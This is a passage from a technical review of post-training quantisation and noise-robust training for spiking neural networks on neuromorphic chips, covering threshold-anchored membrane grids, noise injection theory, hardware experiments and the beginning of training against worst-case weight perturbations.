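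Changing one weight by one level often changes no spike count, so the first term alone gives the search little guidance. The margin term sums |V̂ − ϑ| over all wrong spikes, where V̂ is the membrane potential at that time step and |V̂ − ϑ| is how far it would have to move to correct the spike. This term weights the two references in the same way as the first. With it, a change that moves the potential closer to correcting a wrong spike lowers the loss even if the spike is still wrong.

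The population term is the sum of N̂ᵢ − N̄ᵢ, where N̄ᵢ is the weighted average of the two reference counts. It keeps its sign, so an extra spike in one neuron cancels a missing spike in another. This lets the search control the total number of spikes that the next layer receives. The complete loss is

L = L_count + λ · L_margin + μ · L_pop

with λ = 1. The factor μ starts at 0, rises when the layer fires too much and falls when it fires too little. It stays between −0.9 and 0.9, so that balancing the total never outweighs correcting the count of a single neuron.

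Trying every combination of levels is impossible, so the search has two phases. The first phase fixes the weights one input at a time, starting with the inputs that contribute the most current. Each weight can take any of its four nearest levels. To choose among them, the search draws random rounding errors of up to half a step for the weights not yet fixed and picks the level with the lowest average loss over four such draws.

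The second phase revisits every weight up to six times and moves it one level up or down if that lowers the loss. The search chooses these moves using three quarters of the calibration images and checks them on the rest. If the loss on the held-out images rises for an output channel (a group of neurons that share weights), the search restores that channel's previous levels and makes no further changes to them.

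### A grid with the threshold on a boundary

Membrane potentials also take up memory. For a spiking transformer that Sun and colleagues tested, 4-bit weights reduced the memory for one image from 101 to 45.4 MB, and 4-bit membrane potentials reduced it further to 13.0 MB. Quantising the membrane potentials saved almost no energy in the researchers' energy model, where reading weights uses most of the energy.

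Rounding membrane potentials with the weights' step size is simple, but many potentials clip because they usually cover a wider range than the weights. Xie and colleagues measured this in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 4-bit weights and potentials. With the weights' step size, 56.5% of the potentials were at the ends of the range and accuracy was 72.53%, compared with 75.27% at full precision. Their method multiplies the weight step by a power of two chosen for each channel, which reduced clipping to 5.3% and raised accuracy to 74.19%. The method also gives more bits to the more active or sensitive channels.

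SpikeQ builds its membrane grid around the threshold. With K levels in total and n of them below the threshold, the levels are

gⱼ = ϑ + (j − n + ½) · Δ, for j = 0, …, K − 1

where Δ is the step. The threshold lies exactly halfway between two levels, so it is a rounding boundary. Sun and colleagues let a neuron fire when its potential equals or exceeds the threshold, and a potential exactly at the threshold rounds up. The proof that rounding to this grid never flips the current spike then takes two lines:

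- If V ≥ ϑ, the nearest level is at least ϑ + Δ/2, so the neuron still fires.
- If V < ϑ, the nearest level is at most ϑ − Δ/2, so the neuron still stays silent.

Clipping changes nothing, because the grid has at least one level on each side of the threshold.

The guarantee covers only the current time step. With a hard reset, a 2-bit grid for a threshold of 1 can have the levels −0.67, 0, 0.67 and 1.33. A potential of 0.45 rounds up to 0.67. If the neuron has no leak and its next input is 0.35, the potential reaches 1.02 and the neuron fires, although the exact sum is only 0.80.

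The quantisation step Δ also depends on the reset. Under a hard reset, SpikeQ sets Δ = ϑ/(m + ½), where m is the number of levels between 0 and the threshold. Zero is then a level, so the reset needs no further rounding. One level above the threshold is enough, because the reset discards any potential beyond the threshold. Under a soft reset, Δ = ϑ/m, so subtracting the threshold lowers the potential by exactly m levels. For each layer, the method tries all possible grids and keeps the one that changes the fewest spikes on the calibration images.

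### Rounding before firing and after reset

Most earlier methods round the membrane potential only after the neuron's spike decision and any reset, so the full-precision potential still determines whether the neuron fires. Digital chips instead compare the stored potential, which is already rounded, with the threshold.

Suppose a grid has levels at 0.6 and 1.0, the threshold is 1, and the membrane potential is 0.85. If the potential is rounded before it is compared with the threshold, it becomes 1.0 and the neuron fires. The false spike reaches the next layer, and the reset erases the accumulated 0.85. If the potential is rounded after the comparison, the neuron does not fire and starts the next step with 1.0 instead of 0.85. If the leak then halves the potential, the error falls from 0.15 to 0.075 by the next comparison, where it matters only if the potential is very close to the threshold.

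Rounding membrane potentials to an ordinary grid before firing flips the spike decision for every potential in a band beside the threshold. The band is up to half a quantisation step wide, and the error can occur in every neuron at every time step. At 2 bits the steps are large, so the band is wide. The table gives accuracies for 2-bit potentials and full-precision weights. The CIFAR-100 network uses a soft reset, and the transformer uses a hard reset.

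| Membrane grid | CIFAR-100, rounding before firing | CIFAR-100, after reset | ImageNet transformer, before firing | ImageNet transformer, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 73.78% | 73.78% | 72.04% | 72.04% |
| FlowQ | 1.00% | 71.56% | 0.84% | 62.46% |
| PTQ4SNN | 1.00% | 70.23% | 0.14% | 62.26% |
| SpikeQ | 68.60% | 72.96% | 67.87% | 67.88% |
| SpikeQ with a level at the threshold | 44.92% | – | 17.26% | – |

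Like PTQ4SNN, FlowQ makes the ratio between the quantisation steps of the membrane potential and the weights a power of two, but it does so for a whole layer at once. Both methods work well when the membrane potential is rounded after the reset, but their accuracy falls to chance, or close to it, when the potential is rounded before the neuron fires.

The last row shows the ablation of threshold anchoring, in which Sun and colleagues moved the grid so that one level coincided with the threshold but still chose the step by flipped spikes. Accuracy fell by 24 points on CIFAR-100 and 51 on ImageNet. The position of the grid therefore accounts for about three quarters of SpikeQ's lead over competing methods on ImageNet, but only about a third on CIFAR-100. Using the step rule for the wrong reset type lowered accuracy by less than one point on every benchmark.

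With the hard reset, SpikeQ is equally accurate whether it rounds before or after firing. With the soft reset, rounding before firing lowers accuracy by another four points, because the grid needs several levels above the threshold to preserve the surplus potential, which leaves fewer for the range below it.

Rounding after the reset can also greatly reduce accuracy. If the quantisation step is so coarse that potentials just below the threshold round to 0, neurons lose spikes they would have fired one time step later. This happened in an 18-layer network on ImageNet when the grid was chosen by mean squared error instead of flipped spikes, and accuracy fell from 48.29% to 8.07%.

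These bit widths are far smaller than those the chips above use for membrane potentials. If the threshold is 1,000 units of a 16-bit state, the band beside it is at most half a unit wide, or 0.05% of the threshold. The results therefore matter for chips that would use much smaller states to save memory, and they don't suggest that Xylo or Loihi 2 has this problem.

### Accuracy at 4 and 2 bits

The next table compares methods for rounding weights only, with membrane potentials kept at full precision. ResNet here is an 18-layer network. Among the competing methods, GPTAQ, a successor to GPTQ, was strongest at 4 bits in all three tests, and PTQ4SNN was strongest at 2 bits.

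| Weight rounding | CIFAR-100, 4 / 2 bits | ImageNet ResNet, 4 / 2 bits | ImageNet transformer, 4 / 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest level | 70.97% / 1.00% | 36.21% / 0.10% | 40.79% / 0.12% |
| GPTAQ | 73.10% / 59.02% | 62.02% / 26.46% | 69.89% / 2.51% |
| PTQ4SNN | 72.14% / 64.19% | 60.86% / 40.49% | 54.97% / 22.21% |
| SpikeQ | 73.27% / 65.72% | 62.05% / 43.70% | 70.33% / 45.76% |

At 4 bits, SpikeQ leads by less than half a point, which may be chance, since Sun and colleagues calibrated the weights only once per test. In a check on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits, accuracy across three calibrations had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. The quantisation step at 4 bits is fine enough to flip few spikes, whatever the method minimises. At 2 bits the lead is larger, and on the transformer SpikeQ is twice as accurate as its best rival. Removing the margin term lowered the transformer's accuracy by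 5.3 points. The population term mattered most in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

Rounding both weights and potentials, with the potentials rounded before firing, gives the following results. The first four rows are classification accuracies and the rest are standard segmentation and object detection scores, all out of 100.

| Benchmark | Full precision | Both at 4 bits | Only weights at 2 bits | Both at 2 bits |
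|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.60 | 92.41 | 90.28 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.78 | 73.11 | 65.72 | 57.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 62.89 | 60.30 | 43.70 | 15.85 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 72.04 | 70.49 | 45.76 | 36.83 |
| VOC 2012 (segmentation) | 70.86 | 70.32 | 65.74 | 63.00 |
| ADE20K (segmentation) | 34.91 | 34.12 | 29.32 | 27.18 |
| COCO (detection) | 31.38 | 29.80 | 21.30 | 21.26 |

Quantising to four bits loses at most 2.6 points on every benchmark. Two bits are acceptable on CIFAR-10 but fail on ImageNet. The ResNet loses 19 points with 2-bit weights alone, 15 with 2-bit potentials alone, and 47 with both, so the two kinds of error make each other worse. In object detection, quantising the weights causes almost all of the loss.

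Choosing the grid separately for each channel helped in segmentation but caused a problem in the ResNet. Some channels in its first layer received a 2-bit grid with no level between 0 and the threshold. Neurons in these channels could no longer accumulate small inputs, because every positive potential below the threshold rounded to 0. These neurons lost 73% of their spikes.

In their own tests, Xie and colleagues rounded the potential after the reset and also came close to full-precision accuracy with 4-bit weights and an average of 4 bits per potential. A larger version of the transformer reached 75.16% on ImageNet, compared with 75.90% at full precision, and an 18-layer ResNet reached 59.62%, compared with 62.69%. All of these post-training results come from software simulations with at most ten time steps.

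### Similar accuracy, different firing

Two quantised networks can be equally accurate and still fire very differently. In *Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Accuracy*, Smith, Whitehill and Ganji (2026) trained 8-layer and 18-layer spiking networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with quantisation-aware training at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. They either spread the weight levels evenly over a narrow range (−1 to 1) or a wide one (−10 to 10), or used LQ-Net, which learns where to put the levels. All networks ran for four time steps.

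For each channel, they measured the average firing rate on test images. They then used the earth mover's distance to compare the distribution of these rates with that of a full-precision network. This distance is the average amount the rates would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if three channels have rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one network and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the other, the distance is 0.1.

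The table shows the evenly spaced levels in the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordered by step size. The range and the bit width determine the step size. The full-precision network reached 93.3% accuracy.

| Step | Range and bit width | Accuracy | Mean firing rate | Distance from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | ±1, 8 bits | 93.4% | 0.029 | 0.0025 |
| 0.032 | ±1, 6 bits | 93.2% | 0.029 | 0.0032 |
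| 0.078 | ±10, 8 bits | 92.7% | 0.030 | 0.0042 |
| 0.13 | ±1, 4 bits | 92.7% | 0.031 | 0.0048 |
| 0.32 | ±10, 6 bits | 92.6% | 0.052 | 0.0106 |
| 0.67 | ±1, 2 bits | 92.1% | 0.056 | 0.0103 |
| 1.3 | ±10, 4 bits | 91.6% | 0.059 | 0.0127 |
| 6.7 | ±10, 2 bits | 80.8% | 0.212 | 0.1501 |

The 4-bit network with the narrow range and the 6-bit network with the wide range differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy, but the 6-bit network fires 68% more. Smith and colleagues attribute such differences to the wide clipping range. The order of the rows suggests that the wide range matters mainly because it makes the quantisation step coarser, since the 6-bit network falls between the 2-bit and 4-bit narrow-range networks both in that order and in step size. Learned quantisation levels largely avoided the problem. Even at 2 bits with the wide range, LQ-Net reached 92.8% accuracy with a mean firing rate of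 0.034.

The distance is a limited measure of unchanged behaviour. It ignores which channel has which rate, so two networks with the same rates in different channels would have a distance of zero. Smith and colleagues also trained every network from scratch and do not report the distance between two full-precision networks with different random initialisations. Small distances may therefore reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

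Their results for membrane potentials are similar. For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with potentials between −1 and 1, the distance was 0.0139 at 2 bits, 0.0075 at 4 bits and 0.0221 at 8 bits, although they write that it decreases as precision increases.

In these membrane tests, potentials were rounded before the threshold comparison, and accuracy did not collapse at 2 bits. On CIFAR-100, it was 71.9% with potentials between 0 and 1 and 67.1% with potentials between −1 and 1, compared with 75.2% at full precision. Accuracy probably held up because the networks were trained with the rounding. With a threshold of 1 and levels at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, any potential above 0.83 rounds up to 1 and causes a spike, which lowers the effective threshold to 0.83. The weights can adapt to this lower threshold during training, but not if the rounding is applied afterwards. The range from −1 to 1 has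 a coarser step and lowers the effective threshold further, to 0.67, which may explain its lower accuracy.

Extra spikes use energy because the chip reads a weight from memory for every spike that arrives at a synapse. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, estimate that on Loihi 2 each read uses about 26 times as much energy as the addition that many papers count. Their estimates come from a software model, and they took no measurements of their own on a chip. They also found that firing rates depend on details of the simulation. Training software usually delivers a spike to the next layer in the same time step and uses a soft reset, while their model of the chip delivers it one step later, rounds the potential and uses a hard reset. For one convolutional network, firing rates from the training software gave an energy estimate up to 80% higher than rates simulated under the chip's rules did.

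## Training with random parameter noise

Unlike rounding errors, the mismatch errors of a new chip are unknown during training. Noise injection therefore trains the network with random errors of the same typical size, so that it learns weights that work on many simulated chips.

### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random error δ for every weight, for example from a Gaussian with standard deviation ζ · |w|.
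2. Run the forward pass with the weights w + δ and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient and apply the update to the clean weights w.
4. Discard δ and draw new errors for the next step.

After training, the developer deploys the clean weights, and the chip adds its own errors.

Training a spiking network to tolerate mismatch requires keeping the same random weight errors throughout each trial, because the effects of constant errors build up over many input spikes. Errors that change at every time step largely cancel, so training with them would prepare the network for a much easier problem. But if the same errors are kept for too many updates, the weights adapt to that particular simulated chip.

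### What the noise adds to the loss

For small errors, a Taylor expansion shows what this training minimises. Around the clean weights, the loss is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ δᵢδⱼ · ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Averaging over many draws removes the middle term, because the errors have mean zero. It also removes every product of two different errors, because the errors are independent. Only the squares remain:

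E[L(w + δ)] ≈ L(w) + ½ Σᵢ σᵢ² · ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in weight i. The second derivative is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. Noise injection thus adds a penalty of error variance times curvature, which moves the weights towards regions where the loss is flat.

Suppose training can reach two solutions that differ in one weight, which is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The sharp solution has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 50. The flat one has a loss of 0.20 and a curvature of 2.

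| Solution | Expected loss at ζ = 0 | At ζ = 0.1 | At ζ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The sharp solution is better up to a mismatch level of about 0.13, and the flat one is better above it.

If the error is proportional to the weight, the penalty becomes ½ζ² Σᵢ wᵢ² · ∂²L/∂wᵢ². For a single linear neuron with inputs xᵢ and half the squared error as its loss, this is exactly

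½ζ² Σᵢ wᵢ² · xᵢ²

which is a form of L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights, with more weight on strong inputs. With a constant error spread σ, the penalty would be ½σ² Σᵢ xᵢ². It does not contain the weights, so the noise would not affect what this neuron learns. The similarity to other forms of regularisation has a long history. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites early work that compared noise injection to weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and to early stopping.

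An implementation can lose part of this penalty. The perturbed weight is w′ = w · (1 + ζξ), where ξ is a standard Gaussian random number, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (1 + ζξ) · ∂L/∂w′

Some code might use an error of the right size but treat it as a constant when computing the gradient, which drops the factor (1 + ζξ). On average, the gradient then lacks the term ζ² · w · ∂²L/∂w², which pulls a weight towards zero where the loss curves upwards.

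### From a hard threshold to a firing probability

The expansion requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, which a spiking network with discrete time steps does not have. The derivatives of a spike are zero almost everywhere, so the formula taken literally gives a penalty of zero, even though flipped spikes can change the network's output.

Averaging over the noise makes the step smooth. Take a neuron without leak whose inputs all spike together, with weights that add up to a total drive D. Under independent proportional errors, the drive varies between chips with standard deviation

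s = ζ · √( Σᵢ wᵢ² )

and the neuron fires with probability

P = Φ( (D − ϑ) / s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number is below z. On any one chip the neuron either fires or does not, but P changes smoothly with every weight. The average loss over many chips is therefore smooth as well, even though each single network still has a hard threshold.

The slope of P with respect to the drive is a bell-shaped curve around the threshold, much like the derivative that surrogate-gradient training uses for the spike. However, the curve's width depends on the noise, while the surrogate's width is normally fixed. Combining noise injection with a surrogate gradient therefore follows the slope of the average loss only approximately.

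Neurons can also be random by design. *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (2026) reports that, in simulations, networks of such neurons are more accurate than an ordinary spiking baseline when Gaussian noise disturbs the weights at test time.

### One strong synapse or many weak ones

Suppose the threshold is 1, ζ is 0.1 and the total drive is 1.2. If one synapse supplies the whole drive, the standard deviation s is 0.12. The drive exceeds the threshold by 0.2, or 1.67 standard deviations, so the neuron fails to fire in about 5% of draws. If 100 equal synapses supply 0.012 each, their errors mostly cancel and s falls to 0.012. The same margin of 0.2 is now 16.7 standard deviations, so the neuron practically never fails to fire.

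| Equal synapses | Standard deviation of the drive | Draws in which the neuron fails to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 7 in 100 million |
| 100 | 0.012 | practically none |

Gradient descent on the average loss finds this remedy by itself. Differentiating the firing probability gives

∂P/∂wᵢ = (φ(z)/s) · ( 1 − (D − ϑ) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ² )

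where z = (D − ϑ)/s and φ is the Gaussian density. Raising any weight increases the drive, but raising a large weight also adds more noise. With weights of 1.0 and 0.2, the expression in the large brackets is 0.81 for the large weight and 0.96 for the small one. If the neuron ought to fire, training therefore increases the small weight about 19% faster. This preference comes from the dependence of the error on the weight, so an implementation that drops the factor (1 + ζξ) also loses it.

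The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a neuron circuit multiplies its whole input by a factor with a spread of 10%, a neuron with 100 synapses fails as often as a neuron with one. Errors in the neuron's threshold do not average out over its synapses either. Averaging also requires the inputs to spike together, or at least while the neuron still retains the earlier ones, and the chip must be able to store many small weights.

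Training with random noise has difficulty correcting rare failures. A spike that fails in 5% of draws fails about once in 20 training steps, which is often enough to affect the weights. With four synapses, it fails about once in 2,300 steps, so the training signal against the failure is weak. Training against parameter attacks searches for such harmful errors instead of relying on random draws to produce them.

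### A simulated training model for DYNAP-SE2

In *Gradient-descent hardware-aware training and deployment for mixed-signal neuromorphic processors*, Cakal, Maryada and colleagues (2024) extended noise injection from simulation to a physical chip. They trained a small network for DYNAP-SE2, quantised its weights and ran it on the chip.

The researchers trained with DynapSim, a model of the chip in the open-source library Rockpool. DynapSim solves simplified equations of the neuron and synapse circuits in small time steps. Its parameters are the currents that a user sets on the chip rather than abstract weights and time constants. The model is differentiable except at the spike, where the researchers used a surrogate with a constant slope above the reset level. It does not simulate individual transistors or temperature changes from the chip's own heat.

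To simulate mismatch, the software draws the affected parameters from Gaussian distributions centered on their intended values, with spreads based on hardware measurements. It keeps each draw for a set number of epochs, then replaces it with a new one. This method can vary time constants, gains and thresholds as well as weights.

The network had to tell apart two fixed patterns of random spikes. Each pattern had 60 channels, lasted 500 ms and averaged 50 spikes per second per channel. Each of the network's two neurons received all 60 inputs and could send spikes to itself and to the other neuron. One neuron had to fire much more for the first pattern and the other for the second. Training adjusted the 120 input weights and four recurrent weights and left all other parameters at their default values.

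For each pattern, one neuron was supposed to spike at every 1 ms step, or 1,000 times per second, and the other not at all. No neuron came close to that rate, so the loss fell only from 0.50 to 0.46 over a million epochs, but the firing rates still became clearly different. Compiling the simulation made training more than 3,000 times faster, from 15 days to 6.5 minutes on one laptop processor, which makes it practical to train with many noise draws.

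DYNAP-SE2 has four adjustable base weights, and each connection has a 4-bit mask that selects which of them to add together, so the chip cannot store 124 separate weights. With base weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, for example, a trained weight of 0.62 becomes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and one of 0.04 becomes 0. The type of synapse, excitatory or inhibitory, determines the sign. Cakal and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to find base weights and masks that keep the mean squared error of the weights small. The software then uses tables of measured currents to translate the base weights and other parameters into settings for the chip's current generators.

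Quantisation of this kind partly conflicts with noise injection, because proportional noise favours many small weights, which quantisation is most likely to reduce to zero. The autoencoder also minimises the size of the weight errors, but in the SpikeQ experiments, the spikes flipped by those errors predicted accuracy better than the size of the errors did.

The table shows the firing rates of the two output neurons. The ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower one, so it should be high for the two training patterns and close to 1 for other patterns. The simulations include mismatch.

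| Input | Simulation before quantisation | Simulation after quantisation | Physical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 0 | 164 and 14 Hz, ratio 11.7 | 136 and 58 Hz, ratio 2.3 | 18 and 2 Hz, ratio 9.0 |
| Pattern 1 | 24 and 122 Hz, ratio 5.1 | 58 and 144 Hz, ratio 2.5 | 0 and 36 Hz, ratio above 100 |
| Untrained patterns, mean ratio | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Untrained patterns, highest ratio | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

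The chip distinguished the two trained patterns from each other, with ratios well above those for any untrained pattern. Quantisation degraded performance much more in simulation, where the lower of the two ratios for trained patterns was 2.3 and the highest ratio for an untrained pattern was 1.6.

The high ratios on the chip are based on few spikes. In 500 ms, rates of 18 and 2 Hz mean nine spikes and one spike, so a second spike from the quieter neuron would have halved the ratio to 4.5. The chip's neurons also fired far less than in simulation. On untrained patterns, the first neuron fired at 17 Hz instead of 143 Hz. This probably didn't change the decision because the decision compares two neurons, so lowering both rates together does not affect it. The simulated ratios are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 6.8 and 12.2 for the two training patterns instead of 11.7 and 5.1.

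Cakal and colleagues tested 1,000 untrained patterns in simulation but only 10 on the chip, where each run needed manual configuration and took at least five minutes. They also did not deploy a control network trained without noise. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure can work on a physical chip, but not how much the noise injection contributed. With 60 inputs per neuron, many weight errors might have cancelled out even without it.

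### Clipping and L2 regularisation on a memristive chip

Wang and colleagues used a different recipe for their memristive gesture network. They clipped the weights to between −5 and 5 in the first two layers and between −3 and 3 in the last, with a starting threshold of 1. They also clipped the neurons' inputs to between 0 and 5, which mimics an amplifier that cannot exceed its supply voltage. Finally, they used L2 regularisation, which adds

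λ · Σᵢ wᵢ², with λ = 5/(2N)

to the loss. N is the number of training recordings, here 1,176, so λ is about 0.002. Each update then also pulls every weight towards zero, in proportion to its size.

Wang and colleagues used the same programming tolerance for every target conductance, so the error should be roughly constant rather than shrink with the conductance. If the scale from weight to conductance is fixed, smaller weights are therefore relatively less accurate. This contradicts their claim that the smaller weights make variations in conductance matter relatively less.

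When the developer rescales the weights to the full conductance range, regularisation helps only if it has shrunk the largest weights more than the rest. In a layer with typical weights of 0.6 and a single weight of 6, the large weight maps to the full 150 µS and a typical weight to 15 µS. The error of 7.7 µS for a pair of cells is then 51% of the typical weight. Clipping the large weight to 3 doubles the typical weight's conductance to 30 µS, which halves the relative error to 26%.

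L2 regularisation also favours many small weights. One weight of 1.2 adds 1.44λ to the loss, whereas 100 weights of 0.012 add only 0.0144λ. With proportional errors, this has the same benefit as in the synapse example, but on a memristive chip it can backfire because every extra synapse brings its own error. If the error is 5% of the layer's largest weight, the drive from n synapses has a standard deviation of

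s = 0.05 · w_max · √n

The table uses a threshold of 1 and a total drive of 1.2 again.

| Synapses supplying the drive | Largest weight in the layer | Standard deviation of the drive | Draws in which the neuron fails to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.006 | practically none |

Spreading the drive over 100 synapses therefore lowers the failure rate only if the largest weight in the whole layer falls to less than a tenth of its previous value. Otherwise, the rate stays the same or rises.

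Wang and colleagues did not compare networks with and without clipping or L2 regularisation, so the contribution of either is unknown. The regularisation may mainly have reduced overfitting to a small dataset. Even with it, hardware errors lowered accuracy on gestures by five percentage points. On a second dataset, handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, accuracy fell from 98.29% in software to 94.73% with the last layer on the chip.

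### Noise in currents, potentials and spikes

Weight errors reach a neuron through its input current, but circuits also disturb the membrane potential and the output spikes. Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks*, compared all three in simulation. Their network had 20 hidden neurons and classified 92.72% of handwritten test digits correctly. After training, they disturbed the hidden neurons with new random errors at each of 200 time steps. Additive noise had a fixed size, while multiplicative noise grew with the signal:

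x* = x · (1 + √(2D_M) · ξ_M) + √(2D_A) · ξ_A

Here D_M and D_A set the strength of the multiplicative and additive noise, and ξ_M and ξ_A are standard Gaussian random numbers.

Multiplicative noise in the membrane potential lowered accuracy the most. A soft reset limits how far the potential rises, but nothing in this neuron limits how far it falls. Inhibitory input can push the potential to a large negative value, and the noise grows with its magnitude. At a potential of −50 and D_M = 0.01, for example, the error has a standard deviation of 7, seven times the threshold. The noise can push the potential even lower and stop the neuron from firing.

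The researchers then passed each neuron's input current through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Without negative currents, the potential could no longer drift downwards, and most kinds of noise lowered accuracy by no more than about 1%, even at a strength of 1. Additive noise in the input current became the most harmful kind, lowering accuracy by about 5%. A tanh function, which allows values from −1 to 1, did not give this protection. Noise common to all hidden neurons did much less harm than independent noise of the same strength.

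Multiplicative noise in the input current most closely resembles a weight error, since it scales the neuron's whole input. It did little harm, but the noise changed at every time step. At a strength of 1, its standard deviation is 141% of the current in a single step, but only about 10% when averaged over 200 steps. Its effect on the spike count was therefore roughly that of a constant 10% error, so the test does not show that networks tolerate a constant mismatch of 141%.

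Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found membrane noise more harmful than synaptic noise, in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*. They simulated nine-layer networks that ran for four time steps per image. Membrane noise changed the potentials directly, while synaptic noise changed the weight updates during training and not the finished weights. Later updates can correct a bad one, but a deployed network cannot correct its mismatch. Their ranking is therefore relevant to a chip that learns, but it provides little evidence about one that receives finished weights.

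Their method penalizes hidden layers for keeping information about the input beyond what the class label explains, on the theory that such details make the network sensitive to disturbances. It does not depend on a particular noise model. Against strong membrane noise on CIFAR-10, the method reached 64.45% accuracy, compared with 64.08% for a conventional penalty on all information about the input. Both had reached about 88% under weaker noise. Strengthening the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 steadily lowered accuracy at every level of membrane noise. Compressing the hidden representation therefore cannot replace training against the hardware's actual errors, at least for this kind of noise.

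### Training with measured variation

*Otters++* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used measured device errors in a much larger network, a simulated spiking transformer for language tasks. Each neuron fires at most once, and an earlier spike stands for a larger value. The value comes from an indium oxide transistor whose signal decays after a flash of light. With 15 time steps, a spike at step 3 should give a value of 12/15, or 0.8, but the decay differs slightly from run to run.

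During training, the forward pass samples the value from a Gaussian around the average measured curve and cuts it off at the lowest and highest measured responses, which avoids training against errors that the device did not show. The backward pass ignores this noise and uses the gradient of an equivalent non-spiking network with quantised activations.

The trained network had a mean score of 84.17 points over seven language tasks with the average device response. Over 20 trials with sampled variation in the device response, the mean was also 84.17, with a standard deviation of 0.28. An earlier version, which the researchers trained as a non-spiking network and then converted to a spiking one, scored 83.22 with the average response.

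This doesn't establish that noise injection made the network robust, because the newer version also used the spiking forward pass during training, and Yan and colleagues did not test that change without noise. Each neuron also adds up many independent errors, so most of them may cancel, as in the example with 100 synapses. The variation is in the decaying signal and changes from run to run, while the network's 1-bit weights stay exact.

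The gradient used in training may matter as much as the noise. Ordinary surrogate-gradient training uses the disturbed membrane potential at every step, while Pagkalos and Poirazi's method uses only spike counts. In their simulations, the count-trained networks also retained more accuracy when the defects were present during training.

### Training noise of the wrong size or form

A developer has to choose the noise level before knowing the chip's exact errors. In the earlier example with a sharp and a flat solution, training at ζ = 0.1 selects the sharp one. If the chip's mismatch level is actually 0.2, the expected loss is 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the flat solution. Training at 0.2 for a chip with a level of 0.1 selects the flat solution, which has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the sharp one. Too little noise increases the loss more than too much noise in this example,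 but the reverse could be true with other losses and curvatures.

The noise level can also change with time or between devices. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) addresses this in non-spiking networks by making the noise strength itself random. For each training image, the method draws a strength from a Gaussian distribution around a multiple of the expected level, and then adds noise of that strength to the activations. In the second-order approximation, only the average variance matters:

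E[σ²] = σ̄² + v²

where σ̄ is the mean strength and v its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the penalty equals that of fixed noise at 0.11. Any advantage over slightly stronger fixed noise must therefore come from errors too large for the approximation, such as those that flip spikes in a spiking network.

If the noise used in training has a different form from the hardware's errors, training can favour the wrong weights. Proportional noise favours many small weights. A network trained with it for a memristive array could end up like the one in the second row of the clipping table, where the neuron failed in 37% of draws instead of 0.04%. Proportional noise also does not discourage weights of zero, which have errors too in such an array. Constant noise instead encourages larger weights, which do not help on DYNAP-SE2.

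Even noise with the right standard deviation can omit important errors, such as the stuck cells on Wang and colleagues' chip. Gaussian noise with ζ = 0.1 almost never reduces a weight to zero, so it does not prepare a network for stuck cells. The training loop could include them by setting a random 5.5% of the conductances, the share of stuck cells on that chip, to almost zero in each draw. It could also draw errors for thresholds and time constants if the developer knows how much they vary.

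## Training against worst-case weight changes

Büchel and colleagues search for the harmful combinations of errors that random draws seldom produce. At every training step, they use a parameter attack to search for a small weight change that disturbs the network's output as much as possible, then update the network to make it less sensitive to that change.

### The attack

As in the worst-case accuracy tests, the attack may change each weight by at most a fixed fraction of its size, ζ_attack. With ζ_attack = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 can end up between 0.45 and 0.55, and one of 0.05 between 0.045 and 0.055. These ranges form a box with one dimension per weight, which matches the proportional errors of mixed-signal chips. Several earlier methods allowed any change within a ball of fixed radius, which lets small weights change too much and large ones too little.

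The search method, projected gradient ascent, is gradient descent in reverse:

1. Start from the clean weights plus small random errors.
2. Compute how a change in each weight would affect the distance between the clean and the attacked output.
3. Move each weight by ζ_attack · |w| / N in the direction that increases this distance, where N is the number of attack steps.
4. If a weight has left the box, put it back on the nearest edge.
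5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.

With ten steps and ζ_attack = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 moves by 0.005 per step. In a spiking network, step 2 relies on a surrogate gradient, so the search can miss a harmful weight change that the surrogate does not reflect.

The distance between the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that the clean network assigns to class k, and qₖ is the probability after the attack. If the clean network gives two classes 0.8 and 0.2 and the attacked one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label. It has its minimum, zero, at the clean weights, so its gradient there is also zero. Without the random errors in step 1, the search would have no direction to follow.

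### Two losses instead of one

The complete training loss is

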